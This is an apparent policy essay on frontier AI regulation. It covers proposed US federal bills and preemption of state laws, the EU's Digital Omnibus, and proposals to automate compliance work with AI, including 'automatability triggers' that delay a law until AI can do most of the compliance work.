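In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rigorous testing and audits of AI models and for the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower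 pace at the frontier. One proposal is to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

No state law contains anything like the last three principles, so a federal law built on them would set a far higher minimum standard. Complying with it would also mostly involve reducing risk rather than producing documents. A 60-day wait, for example, needs very little paperwork, and a company can't satisfy it by rewriting a document. But these are principles for a future bill, and Anthropic's attempt at actual legislation went badly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that when a draft leaked in October, safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it.

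Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating an AI bill. According to a Reuters report cited by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block a release, allow the company to challenge that decision in court, and override state AI laws. As of mid-September, the senators had published no text and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected a "rocky road" but considered the talks the most likely route to a law in 2026.

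A duty like this would be higher than any state's, since the state laws mostly require developers to describe what they do. It is also vague, so its strength would depend on how courts decide the first few cases.

In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, announced a bill that would require the most advanced models to go through a secure testing environment before release but would make incident reporting voluntary (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). The bill could work well alongside the state laws. If it replaced them, the minimum testing requirement would rise, but developers would no longer have to report incidents.

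### Whether to override the states

Supporters of preemption (overriding state law) usually start with cost. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a piece for the libertarian Cato Institute on Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law must be unifying and preemptive because state patchworks for other digital technologies proved costly, confusing and self-defeating. Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

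For frontier safety, this argument is weaker than it sounds. The three state laws are nearly copies of one another, so a federal law would mostly remove duplicates that take little work to produce. It wouldn't affect the European rules, which take more work to map. The argument is much stronger for the many state laws on chatbots and other products, but most of those would stay in force under the FRONTIER Act, which leaves states free to regulate how companies use AI.

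Supporters of preemption have a better argument based on political bargaining. The Carnegie Endowment looked at earlier technologies and found that federal regulation is most likely when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule. Companies then accept stricter national rules in return for uniformity. On this view, safety advocates should accept preemption in exchange for things no state has achieved, such as a power to stop a dangerous model. If they refuse, they might keep three transparency laws and get nothing else.

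The same history suggests that a federal law should override state laws only if it sets strong requirements of its own. Carnegie found that Congress doesn't typically override state laws without a federal replacement, and that differences between state laws aren't usually enough to justify overriding them. CSIS adds that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry was already doing. A federal law that copied them would give companies uniform rules while requiring little more of them, and it could prevent states from passing stricter laws later.

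Opponents therefore worry that the states' minimum requirements would become the national maximum. Illinois didn't need permission from Congress to add audits to the requirements in California's law. If the federal rules proved too weak, states couldn't add to them this way and would have to wait for Congress, which moves slowly. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, made a related argument against a December 2025 executive order that threatened to withhold federal funds from states with AI laws. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he said that Congress has a responsibility to act but shouldn't punish states for protecting people in the meantime.

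The June draft dealt with this partly by ending preemption after three years. But according to DLA Piper, two of the draft's three sections on frontier safety would have expired then too. A developer would have had to keep its old state crosswalks up to date in case it needed them again. LawAI called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but said Congress shouldn't pass it in that form. LawAI wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

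Preemption could also end state duties before the federal system starts. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that preemption is quick to enact, while the tests and qualified assessors that OpenAI's blueprint relies on don't exist yet. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write its main rules. If it became law on March 1, 2027 and overrode state law immediately, there would be no federal minimum for safety frameworks until at least late August, and agencies often miss such deadlines. Congress could avoid the gap by letting each state duty lapse only when its federal replacement is in force.

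Congress could also pass the federal duties and leave the state laws alone. Illinois could then accept the federal framework and audit through its equivalence clause, and Illinois, California and New York could all accept the federal incident reports. That would remove much of the duplication without preventing states from going further. However, state officials might refuse to accept the federal documents. California and New York also have no equivalence clause for frameworks, though they could add one like Illinois's.

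### The EU's Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's laws on data, cybersecurity and AI.

The proposal's single entry point for incident reports is meant to reduce mapping work. Suppose criminals lock a hospital supplier's computers and steal patients' records. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The GDPR separately requires a notice to the data protection authority within 72 hours. Under the proposal, the supplier would file through one portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would pass the information to the right authorities. Unlike under an equivalence clause, all the same regulators would still receive the information.

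The portal would help frontier developers less than other companies. The Commission proposed it for reports under NIS2, the GDPR and the EU's rules on financial firms' computer systems, digital identity and critical infrastructure, but not for the serious incident reports that developers send to the AI Office. If someone stole both a developer's model weights and its customers' data, the developer would still have to report separately to the AI Office. Adding those reports to the portal would be an obvious improvement, but the portal would then hold details of unrepaired weaknesses at AI companies, making it an attractive target for hackers.

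The Commission proposed looser reporting duties along with the portal. Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach under the GDPR, and would have to notify the authority only when the breach is likely to put people at high risk. The longer deadline would give staff another day to contain the attack, but neither change is needed to stop companies from entering the same facts twice. Regulators would learn less if companies had fewer reporting duties, but not if companies only filed fewer copies of the same report.

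The package would also delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission wanted the rules to begin once technical standards were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. The delay wouldn't cover frontier developers' duties on severe risks, which the Commission can already enforce.

### Letting AI do the paperwork

The other approach is to lower the cost of following the rules without changing them. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that AI will soon do many compliance tasks cheaply, so estimates of regulation's cost that ignore AI progress are too high. They say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI.

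They expect AI to follow changes in the law, turn legal requirements into company procedures, file transparency reports, train employees and correspond with regulators. Mapping work consists largely of tasks like these. AI is especially well suited to producing a crosswalk, because it only has to compare texts and a lawyer can check its answer against them. If a fourth state passed a frontier law, an AI system could compare it with the other three overnight and list the differences.

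They also expect AI to take over some of the safety work itself, such as attacking a model to find its weaknesses, running safety tests and strengthening cybersecurity. Some developers already use AI to attack models, as Anthropic does to test its own safeguards. There is little public evidence that developers use AI to draft their filings under the frontier laws, or that regulators use it to read them, but a company that drafted filings this way would have no particular reason to announce it.

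Some costs would remain, because an AI agent can't guard a data centre or shorten a fixed period such as the twenty business days that the Code recommends for outside evaluators. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore disagree with the law professor Paul Ohm, who expects AI to drive the cost of compliance close to zero.

### Tying a law's start to automation

O'Keefe and Frazier warn that if a law takes effect before AI can make it cheap to follow, companies have to pay the full cost of compliance in the meantime. They propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until AI can do most of the compliance work.

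O'Keefe and Frazier give the example, with placeholder figures, of a ban on exporting certain models without permission. It would cover models that used more than $10 million of computation and would make an untrained person at least 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost of doing so. Today, human experts have to decide whether a model meets the second condition. Under the proposed trigger, the law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could make that decision for no more than $10,000 per model, with false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 1% each. The test would have to be available to every company on fair terms and produce a summary for people to review.

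Such a test would be accurate enough to be useful. If developers submitted 200 models and four were dangerous, the test would wrongly flag about two harmless ones and have roughly a 4% chance of missing at least one of the four.

But it would be very hard to show that a test is that good. Officials would need a collection of models already known to be dangerous or harmless. Even if the test caught every dangerous one, the collection would need about 300 of them for officials to be 95% confident that the test misses no more than 1%. Even a long laboratory trial can leave it unclear whether a single model helps people make a pathogen, as Anthropic found. So the trigger might not fire until long after dangerous models were common.

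O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a trigger could make a law start too late. It would also give developers, the companies best able to build the automated test, a reason not to build it, because the law wouldn't bind them until the test existed. Other firms might build it, though, if they expected a market for it. A final deadline like the ones in the Digital Omnibus would reduce the danger of delay, because the law would then take effect whether or not the test existed.

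A trigger makes more sense for filings, because officials can easily check whether an AI system can complete a registration form or condense a risk assessment. But it would make little difference there, since current systems can probably do this work already.

Testing safeguards raises the same difficulty as the pathogen test. AI can run thousands of attacks on a filter and report that none succeeded. But it can't settle whether those attacks resembled what a determined terrorist would try, which is an open research problem. It also can't settle how much remaining risk is acceptable, which is a decision somebody has to answer for.

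### If filing becomes nearly free

If paperwork takes less work to produce, regulators may ask for more of it. They now have some reason to hold back, because companies complain about the cost. Suppose a developer sends 12 summaries a year and spends 20 hours on each, or 240 hours in total. AI then cuts the work to two hours of checking per summary. If regulators respond by asking for 120 summaries, the developer's staff will again spend 240 hours, and the regulators will have ten times as much to read.

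Regulators might also learn less from the filings. A clear root cause analysis used to be some evidence that a person had investigated, because it was hard to write one otherwise, but a language model can now write a convincing one from a few log files. The company may learn less too. Karnofsky found that writing Anthropic's report on its safeguards made the safeguards' weaknesses easier to see, and people who only skim a report before approving it don't get that benefit.

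This objection is persuasive for summaries and descriptions, which make up most of what the American laws require, but less so for evidence that a regulator can check. An AI system could have compared every file with Anthropic's records, so it might have detected the missing transcripts sooner than the staff did. Automation makes it practical for a regulator to ask for the logs and transcripts themselves, which nobody would have had time to read before.

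O'Keefe and Frazier expect regulators to automate as well. An official could then request the specific information that matters instead of "broad, costly disclosures", and a company could get an answer to a legal question almost immediately. They also suggest rewarding companies that use approved compliance software, for example with fewer inspections or a presumption that they obeyed the law. A company would lose this protection if it gave the software misleading information.

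Offering fewer inspections to developers that install approved software is the riskiest of these ideas. Websites bought consent software to comply with the GDPR, and most of the notices that researchers examined still fell short of the law's minimum. An AI developer could likewise face fewer inspections just when its safeguards needed checking. Limiting the offer to duties where a mistake is easy to find, such as meeting a deadline, would be safer.

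Regulators would also have to decide whose AI to trust. The most capable models come from the companies they supervise, so an official might use Anthropic's model to review Anthropic's safety report. Checking each filing with a competitor's model would help, but it wouldn't protect against weaknesses that all the models share. The company being reviewed could also reasonably object to sharing its secrets with a rival's system.
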